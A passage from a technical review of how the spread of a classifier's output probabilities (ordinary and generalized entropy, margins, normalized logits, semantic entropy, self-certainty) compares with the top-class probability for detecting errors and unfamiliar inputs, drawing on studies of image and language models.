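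A fairer test would change the classes and keep the images. CIFAR-100 allows this because each image has one of 100 narrow labels and one of 20 broad ones. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested 20 methods of detecting unfamiliar images. Many of these methods use internal features or logits. For seven of those, with clean training labels, going from 20 classes to 100 raised AUROC for four and lowered it for three, with changes from −2.9 to +5.6 points. The number of classes had no consistent effect on these seven methods, although they do not directly measure the spread of the probabilities.

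The figures from Ullah and Khojasteh also show roughly how the remainder divides. A lead of 5.5 means the runner-up has about 0.4 percent of the leader's probability, which is around two-thirds of the median remainder on CIFAR-100. For the other two networks, the runner-up's estimated share of the remainder is 60 to 70 percent. The typical forecast therefore divides its tiny remainder more like A than like B. Many forecasts are far less certain, though. On CIFAR-100, 13.4 percent of images had a lead below 1, as A does (0.41).

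Probability is similarly concentrated with larger sets of classes. In *Accelerated Training for Massive Classification via Dynamic Class Selection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a face-recognition network with about 87,000 classes, one per person. By the end of training, the 1,000 most probable classes for each picture together had over 95 percent of the probability on average. *Beyond Top-1* reports a median entropy of 0.018, or 1.02 effective classes, for a ResNet-50 with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Three-quarters of the network's predictions had an entropy below 0.2, but a few exceeded 3, which corresponds to 20 effective classes.

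### Generalized entropy

The many tiny probabilities at the end of a long list might still contain useful information. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, designed a measure of spread that is much more sensitive to them than ordinary entropy. Their aim was to detect unfamiliar images using only a classifier's probabilities. They reason that training pushes the forecasts for familiar images toward a probability of 1 for one class, so even a small departure from that pattern may be a warning. Their score, generalized entropy, is

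G = Σ pₘ^γ (1 − pₘ)^γ

The sum covers the M largest probabilities, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Liu, Lochman and Zach use γ = 0.1, which makes small probabilities count heavily:

| Probability of a class | Its part of ordinary entropy | Its part of generalized entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 0.0444 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.25 |

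With ten classes, B scores 7.4. A scores 1.7 if its eight zero probabilities are exact, but 3.7 if each is really one in a million.

This sensitivity becomes a problem with many classes. Suppose A has 998 tiny probabilities instead of eight, each one in a million. They add 251 to the score, while the two leading classes add 1.7. If the tiny probabilities fall to one in ten million, their contribution drops to 199. This meaningless change outweighs any difference between the leading classes. Liu, Lochman and Zach therefore keep only the largest 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 probabilities, which here reduces the change from about 52 to 5. The tail still has a large influence, but the remaining classes are those most likely to be related to the image.

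Liu, Lochman and Zach tested the score on six ImageNet classifiers with four collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives the average AUROC over the four collections.

| Classifier | Top-class probability | Entropy | Largest logit | Generalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 0.770 | 0.786 | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| DeiT | 0.794 | 0.806 | 0.768 | 0.846 |
| RepVGG | 0.780 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.813 |
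| ResNet-50-D | 0.780 | 0.788 | 0.755 | 0.828 |
| Swin | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.884 | 0.915 |
| ViT | 0.893 | 0.919 | 0.946 | 0.943 |
| Average | 0.816 | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.857 |

Ordinary entropy beat the top-class probability on every classifier, and generalized entropy beat both. This is good evidence that the rest of the probability vector helps detect unfamiliar images. Liu, Lochman and Zach report that generalized entropy improved on earlier methods by at least 3.5 points on average, but it improved on ordinary entropy by 2.7 points. They also say it is the best score on every classifier among methods that need no training data, but the largest logit and the energy score both did slightly better on ViT.

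The settings may also suit these test images unusually well, because Liu, Lochman and Zach examined different values of γ and M on the same collections. They then ran tests on two collections of scenes that they had not used to choose the settings. The supplement to *GEN* reports an average AUROC on those two collections of 0.839 for generalized entropy and 0.831 for the top-class probability, a lead of 0.8 points compared with 4.2 before.

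Keeping only the largest values helped most of the classifiers. Adding smaller probabilities made detection worse except on ViT, and the supplement reports the same pattern for the energy score when it uses only the largest logits. Researchers disagree on which ranks to keep. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* describes a 2024 method, TRIM, that uses the 7th to 16th largest probabilities and so ignores the top class's probability.

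### Classes that mean the same thing

All these measures treat every pair of classes as equally different. Suppose the nine rivals in B are nine names for the same object. A user who cares only about the object would add their probabilities, which gives 0.6 for the leader and 0.4 for the object. This is the same distribution as A, although the network's output for B has not changed.

Entropy has an exact rule for this kind of grouping:

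entropy of the classes = entropy of the groups + Σ P_g × (entropy within group g)

P_g is the total probability of group g, and the entropy within a group uses that group's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. For B, the rule gives 1.552 = 0.673 + 0.4 × 2.197. Merging removes the last term, so it either lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged.

Similar classes can have almost the same effect as identical ones. For the dog photograph in the discussion of the maximum-logit score, the network gave each of five breeds a probability of about 0.20, and the entropy was 1.71. Merging the breeds into "dog" lowers the entropy to 0.11. The network had put nearly all its probability on dogs, but a measure of spread over 1,000 classes could not show this. *Beyond Top-1* gives husky and malamute, and convertible and sports car, as typical pairs of leading class and runner-up on images where ten networks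 ranked the same class second.

Whether to merge classes depends on the decision, so someone counting dogs would treat the five breeds as one class and a breeder would treat them as five. Classes can also be partly alike, and the pair weights that Dadalto and colleagues added to the Gini index can express this. With full weight for every pair, B scores 0.62. If the pairs among its nine rivals have half weight, B scores 0.55, and if they have no weight, it scores 0.48, the same as A. Engineers could set these weights by how similar the classes are in meaning instead of learning them from past errors.

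Merging different wordings of the same answer can also change the predicted answer. Suppose the correct answer has three wordings with probability 0.2 each, and a wrong answer has a single wording with probability 0.4. The wrong answer ranks first until the three wordings are merged, which gives the correct answer a total of 0.6.

| Treatment | Most probable answer | Its probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
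| Each wording is a class | Wrong | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| The three wordings are merged | Correct | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Only one of the three is on the list, and the rest is rescaled | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The last row is the most misleading because leaving out two of the correct wordings and rescaling makes the wrong answer look more certain by every measure. A method such as Top-versus-All could lower the 0.67 if answers like this were often wrong in labeled examples, but it could not recover the correct answer.

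### Competition between wordings

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Researchers can therefore use a language model as a classifier by calculating the probability of each permitted answer and choosing the most probable one.

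Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may give a high probability to some kind of bath but put most of it on "bathtub", which is not an option. They also report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" first when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A."

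Their remedy is to divide by how probable the wording is in general:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | a generic prompt)

The generic prompt can be as short as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic prompt, while "puddle" has 0.01 and 0.005. Dividing the first probability by the second gives scores of 100 and 2, so the rare but fitting phrase scores higher. These scores are ratios rather than probabilities, so they can exceed 1, and their entropy has no clear meaning unless they are rescaled.

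For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0 to 66.7 percent on CommonsenseQA. It lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 percent on the easier questions of ARC, another science test. The correction also changes the scores in ways other than removing competition between wordings, so it is impossible to tell from accuracy alone how much of the gain came from removing that competition.

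Some of the original examples are also fragile. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) repeated two of them with GPT-2 and RedPajama. Both models again failed the bath question, but both correctly rated "U.S. of A." above "Canada". Neither was the model in the original example, and the prompts listed the permitted answers, which may have made the unusual wording "U.S. of A." more probable. "Whirlpool bath" was also listed in the prompt, so the failure on the bath question may have had a cause other than competition.

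Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition could matter. The ideal method would add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer, but nobody can list them all. It is easy, however, to calculate the total probability of the listed answers. Everything else, including any missing synonyms, must fit into what is left. Competition therefore cannot change the chosen answer if

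1 − (total for the listed answers) < (largest listed probability) − (second-largest)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", merging them would raise "puddle" to only 0.45. In the last row of the table above, the listed answers have 0.4 and 0.2 before rescaling, so the unlisted 0.4 is larger than the 0.2 margin between them. The top answer therefore fails the check, and merging does reverse it. Failing the check does not prove that competition caused an error, because the unlisted probability may belong to something else.

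Wiegreffe and colleagues tried to reduce competition by listing the answers in the prompt and adding worked examples. For models trained to follow instructions and given two examples, competition could have affected at most 5 percent of the predictions on each of three question sets. But removing it did not reliably improve accuracy. For two models trained only to predict the next token, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, listing the answers raised their total probability but substantially lowered accuracy. The correction by Holtzman and colleagues helped when the prompt did not list the answers, but generally reduced accuracy for the models that benefited from seeing them. This suggests that competition does distort the probabilities but is often not the main reason for wrong answers.

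Other researchers still use simple precautions. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) relies on consistent formatting and careful prompts, without correcting the probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) groups the probabilities of phrases by meaning and separately records the "unexpressed mass", the probability outside all the listed meanings. Recording it avoids the error in the last row of the table, where rescaling hid that 40 percent of the probability was missing.

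### Semantic entropy and self-certainty

Answers can also be grouped by meaning without a list of them. To measure semantic entropy, the user asks a language model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Kuhn and colleagues introduced this in 2023, and a 2024 version uses it to detect invented answers. For example, a model asked ten times might give one answer in three wordings, twice each, and a rival answer four times in the same wording. The entropy is then 1.33 over wordings and 0.67 over meanings, as in the table above.

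Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this kind of estimate as noisy. If an answer's true probability is 0.6, an estimate from ten attempts has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The result also depends on which person or program judges whether two answers mean the same thing. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, so the method can only detect errors when the model's answers differ in meaning.

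Self-certainty, a score from 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. It does not group anything, and it uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary. For one position in the answer, with V possible tokens, it is

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ log(V × pₖ)

Each token's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's forecast, and the score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens. The divergence is zero when every possible token is equally probable and rises as the forecast becomes more uneven.

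If A and B were forecasts over a vocabulary of ten tokens, B's self-certainty would be 0.55. A's would be 3.4 if each of its zeros were replaced with one in a thousand, and 8.9 if each were replaced with one in a million. Self-certainty therefore depends mostly on the smallest probabilities. So does the maximum-logit score when logits average zero, and the two scores then rank forecasts with the same vocabulary and top-class probability in the same order.

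Self-certainty gives every token the same weight in its average, however improbable the token is. In a vocabulary of 50,000, dividing a probability of 0.6 equally among three synonyms, instead of giving it all to one and leaving the others at one in a million each, changes the score by only about 0.0005. Competition between wordings therefore hardly affects self-certainty, but neither does the balance between the leading answers. Liu, Lochman and Zach cut off the tail for image classifiers because they found it noisy. Self-certainty can work only if the tail of a language model's forecast is more informative than the tail they cut off.

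### What users of language models can see

Using only the two largest label probabilities sometimes avoids part of the wording problem. In *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) had three language models label texts by stance, ideology and framing. They ranked the labels from least to most certain and measured how quickly a person checking them in that order would find the errors. A random order scores about 50 on their scale. Ranking by the probability of the top token averaged 57.9, and ranking by the difference between the logarithms of the two largest label probabilities averaged 64.2.

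The difference did better in six of the nine combinations of model and task. The largest improvement was for GPT-4o on ideology, from 42.4 to 63.3. Farr and colleagues observe that GPT-4o often gave its top token a low probability even when the other measures indicated an easy text. A difference of logarithms corrects for this if the missing probability lowers both labels by the same factor. For example, labels with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.03 have the same log difference as labels with 0.9 and 0.09. The improvement may therefore come more from correcting for probability lost to tokens outside the list than from any advantage the margin would have over the top-class probability in an ordinary classifier.

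Many commercial language models do not provide token probabilities, so users have to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions and found between 1 and 13 distinct confidence levels for each combination of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini produced only two levels on one set, so a user who wanted to keep the most confident 70 percent of its predictions might have no threshold that kept that share.

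Sun and colleagues obtained up to 282 levels by asking ten narrower questions about each input and combining the answers. But more levels did not always improve the ranking. For GPT-4.1-mini on BoolQ, a set of reading questions, the combined score had 184 levels but separated yes from no much less well than the stated confidence did. All these tasks had two classes, so a single number described the whole forecast. With ten classes, a stated confidence of 0.6 could mean either A or B.

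A commercial service may alter its classifier's probabilities even when it returns the full vector. Competitors can train a copy of a classifier on its outputs, and the probabilities of the lower-ranked classes are especially useful for this. Ullah and Khojasteh's defense distorts each vector as much as possible without changing the top label. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the copies' accuracy by 17.4 percentage points and left the service's accuracy unchanged. Users who need only the label are unaffected, but entropy or a margin calculated from such a vector would partly measure the distortion.

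## Whether spread predicts errors once the top score is known

When two forecasts have the same top-class probability, as A and B do, knowing their spread helps to find wrong labels only if networks err more often on one kind of forecast than on the other. Most experiments test this only indirectly, by ranking the same predictions by several confidence scores and comparing how well each ranking separates correct labels from wrong ones. If entropy and the top-class probability tie, the spread may hold no extra information, or the test may have contained few forecasts that the two scores could rank differently.

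### A confident network with ten classes

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) compared the two scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network labeled 92.92 percent of 10,000 test images correctly and mislabeled the other 708. The last two columns show how many wrong labels remain if a user keeps only the most confident 50 or 90 percent of predictions.

| Score | AUROC | AURC | Errors at 50% coverage | Errors at 90% coverage |
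|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.9230 | 0.0086 | 8 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 | 0.0086 | 8 | 281 |
| Both combined | 0.9235 | 0.0086 | 8 | 282 |
| Feature distance | 0.8224 | 0.0185 | 48 | 461 |
| All three combined | 0.8814 | 0.0136 | 34 | 286 |

Entropy and the top-class probability ranked the images almost identically, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000. The choice between them also made no practical difference when Gogulapati set thresholds with a statistical guarantee that fewer than 5 percent of the accepted labels would be wrong. The threshold on top-class probability accepted 8,480 test images, and the threshold on entropy accepted 8,482.

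Such close agreement is unsurprising for a network this confident. On a separate set of 1,000 images, its average top-class probability was 0.981, although only 92.4 percent of its labels were right. With ten classes and a top-class probability of 0.98, entropy must lie between 0.098 and 0.142, depending on how the other classes divide the remaining 0.02. A forecast split between only two classes has an entropy of 0.142 when its top-class probability is 0.968. At this level of confidence, entropy can rank two predictions differently from top-class probability only if their top-class probabilities differ by about 0.01 or less. Near 0.6, the rankings can disagree across much larger differences. B's entropy of 1.55 is higher than that of any forecast split between two classes, even an exact tie.

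The "both combined" row comes closest to showing what spread adds once the top-class probability is known. Gogulapati fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the chance of error from a weighted sum of the top-class probability and entropy. Adding entropy raised AUROC by 0.0005, with a 95 percent interval from −0.0004 to 0.0015, so there was no clear gain.

The fitted weights do have a consistent direction. At a fixed top-class probability, higher entropy raised the estimated chance of error. At a fixed entropy, a higher top-class probability also raised it. The top class can gain probability without lowering the entropy only if the remaining probability becomes more evenly divided, so both weights give a forecast like B a higher estimated risk than one like A. But the two scores are nearly duplicates, and Gogulapati fitted the formula to only 76 errors, so the individual weights are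 unreliable.

The feature-distance results suggest that such a formula is also a weak test for extra information. Before its last layer, the network describes each image with 512 numbers. Gogulapati measured how far these were from the average for correctly labeled images of the predicted class. The distance averaged 0.558 for correct labels and 0.714 for wrong ones, so it carried some information about errors. Yet adding it to the other two scores lowered AUROC by 0.042. Gogulapati suggests, but did not test, that noise in the distance reordered the many confident predictions, whose probabilities differ only slightly. The error counts fit this explanation, since the combined score did much worse at 50 percent coverage but hardly worse at 90 percent.

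Including distance did the most harm when calibration data were scarce. With 250 calibration images, no threshold on the distance score or the three-part score could guarantee an error rate below 5 percent, while the scores without distance gave that guarantee for about 71 percent of the test images. A combined score can therefore be worse than its best component, so the negligible gain from adding entropy does not prove that spread was uninformative. All these results come from a single training run.

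### Several kinds of entropy

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier made a broader comparison of 22 scores on image collections of 10, 20, 100 and 200 classes. They used a convolutional network trained in three ways and an existing vision transformer that they adapted. For the convolutional networks, the best predictors of ordinary errors on familiar images were the top-class probability, generalized entropy and the confidence outputs that the training methods add to the network. For the transformer, they were generalized entropy and the top-class probability.

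Four other kinds of entropy took part:

- ordinary entropy
- collision entropy, which ranks predictions in exactly the same order as the Gini index
- Rényi entropy, with a setting that gives extra weight to small probabilities
- guessing entropy, the average number of guesses needed to find the true class when guessing from most to least probable, which is 1.4 for A and 3.0 for B

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do not single out any of these four scores as the best at predicting ordinary errors, so using more of the probability vector is not enough by itself to make a score outperform the others.

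The paper gives numbers for six of the 22 scores on CIFAR-10, averaging each score's rank over 15 trained networks. Generalized entropy had an average rank of 1.67, the learned confidence output 2.20, the top-class probability 3.07 and the energy score 5.53. The difference between generalized entropy and the top-class probability was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the learned output. The practical difference may still be small, since in the one run for which the paper lists the underlying values, generalized entropy was only 2.5 percent better than the top-class probability on a modified version of AURC.

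This is modest evidence that spread helps predict errors on such networks. It suggests that errors are more likely when the probability outside the top class is spread over many classes, because generalized entropy gives small probabilities a lot of weight and ranks A as far more certain than B. Part of generalized entropy's lead could come from its additional settings, the exponent and the number of classes it includes.

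Earlier studies also found that the top-class probability performs well compared with other scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe FD-Shifts, a benchmark of failure detection in which simple scores often remained competitive. They also describe a 2023 study of medical images in which no score beat the top-class probability for every source of failure. Cattelan and Silva mention a related 2023 finding about networks that learn a special output for deciding when to abstain. For several of these networks, discarding that output after training and using the top-class probability instead improved selective classification.

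### Star ratings by unfamiliar reviewers

The results most favorable to entropy come from Yona and colleagues, who trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the ratings of Amazon reviews from one to five stars. The test reviews were written by people with no reviews in the training data. Yona and colleagues compared ordinary training with IRM and GroupDRO, two methods for handling distribution shift. The table gives calibration errors averaged over three runs (lower is better). The last score is the largest probability minus the average of the second and third largest.

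| Training and temperature | Top-class probability | Entropy | Margin | Top minus average of next two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untuned | 10.71 | 2.70 | 10.70 | 7.58 |
| Ordinary, tuned | 1.99 | 1.42 | 10.38 | 5.53 |
| IRM, untuned | 17.08 | 8.30 | 12.76 | 12.99 |
| IRM, tuned | 2.71 | 2.06 | 7.23 | 4.17 |
| GroupDRO, untuned | 5.73 | 4.87 | 15.86 | 7.29 |
| GroupDRO, tuned | 1.92 | 2.56 | 13.79 | 6.54 |

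With ordinary training and no tuning, entropy cut the calibration error by three-quarters. After temperature scaling, its advantage shrank from 8.01 to 0.57. For GroupDRO, tuning reversed the order, but the reversal could be due to chance because entropy's standard deviation across the three runs (1.20) is larger than the gap (0.64).

These figures measure calibration, not how well the scores rank errors. Yona and colleagues put every score on a scale from 0 to 1 and checked whether predictions scored at 0.8, say, were right 80 percent of the time. The entropy score is 1 minus the normalized entropy. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to one rating and 0.1 to another, and is right on 80 percent of such reviews. Its top-class probability is too high by 0.10, while the entropy score is 0.80 and looks almost perfectly calibrated. Entropy is better calibrated here only because its score is lower. Any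 other function that maps 0.9 to 0.8 would do the same without using the other classes.

The margin's scale raises its calibration error. If forecast A's probabilities are exactly right, its label is correct 60 percent of the time, but its margin is only 0.2. Even a classifier whose probabilities are exactly right would therefore seem badly calibrated if judged by its margin. The margin's high calibration errors after tuning, between 7.23 and 13.79, do not show that it is bad at finding wrong labels.

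Yona and colleagues also measured what they call sharpness, which is more informative about ranking. They sorted the predictions by score, divided them into equally large groups and calculated the variance in accuracy between the groups. With two groups, accuracies of 90 and 50 percent give a variance of 0.04, while 75 and 65 percent give only 0.0025. Stretching or squeezing the scale of a score does not change the groups, so it cannot affect sharpness. After tuning, entropy was sharper than the top-class probability for GroupDRO and at least as sharp for the other two training methods. This supports a real benefit from spread, although Yona and colleagues show its size only in a graph and chose a separate temperature for each score.

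### Eighty-four ImageNet classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tested the scores on far more networks, all trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To compare networks of different accuracy, they divided each network's excess AURC by that of a random ranking, whose AURC equals the error rate:

normalized AURC = (AURC − best possible) / (error rate − best possible)

The result is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one.

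They looked closely at EfficientNet-V2-XL, which ranked its predictions worst in an earlier survey, and VGG16, which is less accurate but ranks its predictions well. "Tuned" in the table means they chose the temperature with the lowest AURC, rather than the best calibration, on 5,000 labeled images. They measured the results on the other 45,000.

| Score | EfficientNet, untuned | EfficientNet, tuned | VGG16, untuned | VGG16, tuned |
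|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.440 | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.194 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| Gini index | 0.449 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.184 |
| Margin | 0.382 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Lead in logits | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.205 |

Temperature scaling multiplies the gap between the two largest logits by the same factor for every prediction, so it cannot change how this score ranks predictions. Cattelan and Silva trace the score's practical use in selective classification to a 1990 system for reading handwritten zip codes.

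Untuned entropy did worse than the top-class probability on both networks, and much worse on EfficientNet. On EfficientNet, the margin did better than the top-class probability, and the lead in logits did better still. On VGG16, no other score beat the top-class probability. After tuning, the choice of score hardly mattered on either network.

The same pattern holds on average across all 84 classifiers. Each figure below is the reduction in normalized AURC compared with the untuned top-class probability.

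| Score | Untuned | Temperature chosen for calibration | Temperature chosen for ranking | Normalized logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0 | 0.037 | 0.058 | 0.068 |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| Gini index | 0 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.068 |
| Margin | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| Lead in logits | 0.055 | – | – | 0.062 |
| Largest logit | 0 | – | – | 0.069 |

Cattelan and Silva counted every loss, and every gain below 0.01, as zero. The zeros for untuned entropy and the Gini index therefore mean neither score beat the top-class probability by more than 0.01 on any of the 84 networks. This is the clearest evidence against replacing the top-class probability with an untuned measure of spread when there are many classes.

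The averages leave out losses because a user can test a new score on labeled examples and keep the old one if it does better. For someone who switches without checking, the averages are too optimistic. For instance, the lead in logits has an average gain of 0.055 but would have done worse than the old score on VGG16.

### Why a diffuse remainder can be harmless

Cattelan and Silva attribute the poor rankings to underconfidence. Networks with very high top-class probabilities tended to rank their errors well, while networks with lower top-class probabilities were usually easy to improve. An underconfident network typically gives too much probability to classes unrelated to the image.

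They suspect that training methods such as label smoothing are the cause, but they have not established this. Label smoothing trains the network to assign slightly less than 1 to the correct class and to share the rest among all the classes. A network trained this way may spread the remaining probability over many classes even for an image it recognizes easily.

Suppose a model gives an easy image 0.9 for the correct class and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 999 classes. The entropy is 1.02, so by this measure the image is more uncertain than forecast A, which is close to a tie between two classes but has an entropy of only 0.67. A temperature of 0.5 removes nearly all of the probability spread over the 999 classes. The easy image's top-class probability rises to more than 0.999 and A's only to 0.69, and A is then the more uncertain forecast by both entropy and top-class probability.

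The figures from Le Coz and colleagues showed a useful reordering of this kind for one ImageNet network, and these results extend it to many more. The temperatures that worked best for ranking were generally below 1, which favors forecasts that spread the remaining probability widely across the other classes. On the networks that improved, the forecasts that moved up must therefore have been right more often, on balance, than those they overtook, even though they started with an equal or lower top-class probability. For these networks, the other probabilities helped to predict errors, but wider spread among them was associated with fewer errors.

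A tuned top-class probability therefore already draws on the rest of the vector, which explains why entropy has almost nothing to add after tuning.

### Normalized logits

The best repair that Cattelan and Silva found does not use softmax at all. It subtracts the average logit m from every logit and compares the largest result with the overall size of the list:

score = (z₁ − m) / (Σ |zₖ − m|^q)^(1/q)

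Here z₁ is the largest logit and q is a whole number that the engineer chooses. A large q makes the biggest terms dominate the sum, so the many logits near the average contribute little. If only the probabilities are available, their logarithms give the same score, because they differ from the logits only by a constant that the subtraction removes.

With q = 5, forecast B scores almost exactly 1. Forecast A scores lower because its second class adds a large term to the sum. Its score is 0.90 if each of its "zeros" is one in a thousand and 0.89 if each is one in a million. Normalizing therefore reverses how the raw maximum-logit score ranks the two forecasts when logits average zero, and it almost removes the influence of probabilities too small to estimate.

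On EfficientNet-V2-XL, using the largest normalized logit as the confidence score lowered the normalized AURC by 62 percent, from 0.440 to 0.169. The network could then reach a 2 percent error rate, which it could not do before, while making predictions for 55.3 percent of the images. Across the 84 classifiers, selective performance after this change depended almost entirely on accuracy, so a user could simply choose the most accurate network. Before the change, the confidence scores of some accurate networks had been poor at identifying errors.

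Normalizing logits also takes little labeled data, since q is the only setting to tune. With 500 tuning images, or one for every two classes, the average gain was 0.067, almost the same as with 5,000. With the same reduction in data, the gain for the top-class probability with a tuned temperature fell from 0.058 to 0.052. A fixed q of 5 or 6 worked nearly as well as choosing a value for each network, while q = 2, the usual Euclidean norm, gave a gain of only 0.015.

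No method improved on the untuned top-class probability by a meaningful amount for 26 of the 84 networks. On VGG16, normalizing the logits worsened the normalized AURC from 0.184 to 0.202. Cattelan and Silva also tried the method on one network for CIFAR-100 and one for photographs of pets, with good results on both.

### Class count, calibration, shift and task

| Study | Classes | Inputs | What it measured | Result for spread |
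|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gogulapati | 10 | Familiar images | Ranking of errors | Entropy ties with the top-class probability |
| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | 10 to 200 | Familiar images | Ranking of errors | Generalized entropy is level or slightly ahead |
| Yona and colleagues | 5 | Reviews by new people | Calibration and sharpness | Entropy is far ahead untuned, mostly slightly ahead tuned |
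| Cattelan and Silva | 1,000 | Familiar and altered images | Ranking of errors | Entropy is never clearly ahead untuned, and ties when tuned |

These results do not vary consistently with the number of classes. Spread can vary more when there are more classes, but on ImageNet this made untuned entropy perform worse, because much of the variation came from probability the networks scattered over irrelevant classes. Entropy had its largest advantage with only five classes, though that comparison measured calibration rather than ranking.

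Calibration explains more about when spread helps predict errors. Many ImageNet networks were underconfident, and discounting their small probabilities helped. The CIFAR-10 network that Gogulapati tested was overconfident and left almost no probability outside the top class to study. In both the review and the ImageNet experiments, tuning the temperature removed most of the difference between entropy and the top-class probability. Engineers must still decide what to tune it for, because on the ImageNet networks the temperature that gave the best calibration achieved less than two-thirds of the ranking gain available from temperature scaling.

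The effect of distribution shift is harder to judge. Yona and colleagues tested only reviews by unfamiliar people, so we can't tell from their results whether entropy would have had the same advantage on reviews by familiar ones. Cattelan and Silva tested both kinds of input and found that using the other classes could help without shift and still helped under it. The networks that gained from normalized logits on ordinary ImageNet images gained about as much on a newly collected set. They also distorted the images with effects such as noise and blur and measured how many a ResNet-50 could label while keeping its original accuracy of 80.84 percent. At the second of five levels of distortion, it could label 52.3 percent of the images using the top-class probability and 58.6 percent using normalized logits, even though q had been chosen on undistorted images.

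How useful entropy is also depends on the task. In the experiments with generalized entropy described earlier, ordinary entropy detected unfamiliar images better than the top-class probability did on all six ImageNet classifiers. This is compatible with its poor results here, because probability spread widely over the remaining classes can be a good sign that an image belongs to none of the classes without being a good guide to which familiar images the network will mislabel.

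### Comparing error rates at the same top-class probability

A more direct test would hold the top-class probability nearly constant and count errors at different levels of spread. A researcher could take every test prediction with a top-class probability between 0.59 and 0.61, sort them by how evenly the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, and compare the error rates of the least even and most even thirds. Repeating this in other narrow bands would show whether the effect changes with confidence.

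The entropy of the rescaled remainder, which is 0 for A and 2.20 for B, is a better measure for the sorting than total entropy. Even in a narrow band, total entropy partly reflects small differences in the top-class probability.

Anyone running the test would have to state the temperature, because forecasts whose top scores fall in the same band at one temperature can have very different top scores at another. Running the test before and after tuning the temperature would show how much of the effect a single temperature can account for.

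It would also need many uncertain predictions. If the true error rates were 40 percent for compact forecasts and 50 percent for diffuse ones, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 385 predictions in each group. A confident network may produce too few uncertain predictions in any one band, even from 10,000 test images, so the researcher might have to pool several bands or use a harder dataset such as ImageNet.

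Differences between classes could distort the comparison. The network that Gogulapati tested made 708 errors, and 133 of them were confusions between cats and dogs. If predictions split between cat and dog are both common and often wrong, then predictions whose remaining probability is concentrated on few classes will look error-prone in general, even if they are reliable for every other pair. Comparing only predictions with the same top class would reduce this problem but make the groups even smaller.

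A first attempt would not require training a new network, because Gogulapati saved the scores for the test images. Each prediction's top-class probability and entropy are enough to calculate how evenly the remaining probability was divided among the other classes.

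## What spread adds when a whole classifier is judged

Spread can matter to someone choosing between two networks, even if it adds little to the ranking of one network's predictions. Suppose two networks label the same inputs, which belong to ten equally common classes. The first always gives a forecast shaped like A, and when its label is wrong, the true class is always the single rival in the forecast. The second always gives a forecast shaped like B, and when its label is wrong, the true class is equally likely to be any of the nine rivals.

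| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Average top-class probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Average entropy | 0.67 | 1.55 |
| True class among the two most probable | 100% | 64% |

Both classifiers are calibrated across the full probability vector, but the first is more useful because a person checking its labels has only one alternative to consider. Accuracy and ECE don't measure this advantage. Average entropy reflects it, but only because the probabilities in this example are right. An overconfident classifier could also have lower entropy.

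### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number once the true class is known, and in this section a lower score is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes that such rules do not require bins.

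The two most common rules are the log score and the Brier score:

log score = −log p(true class)

Brier score = Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)²

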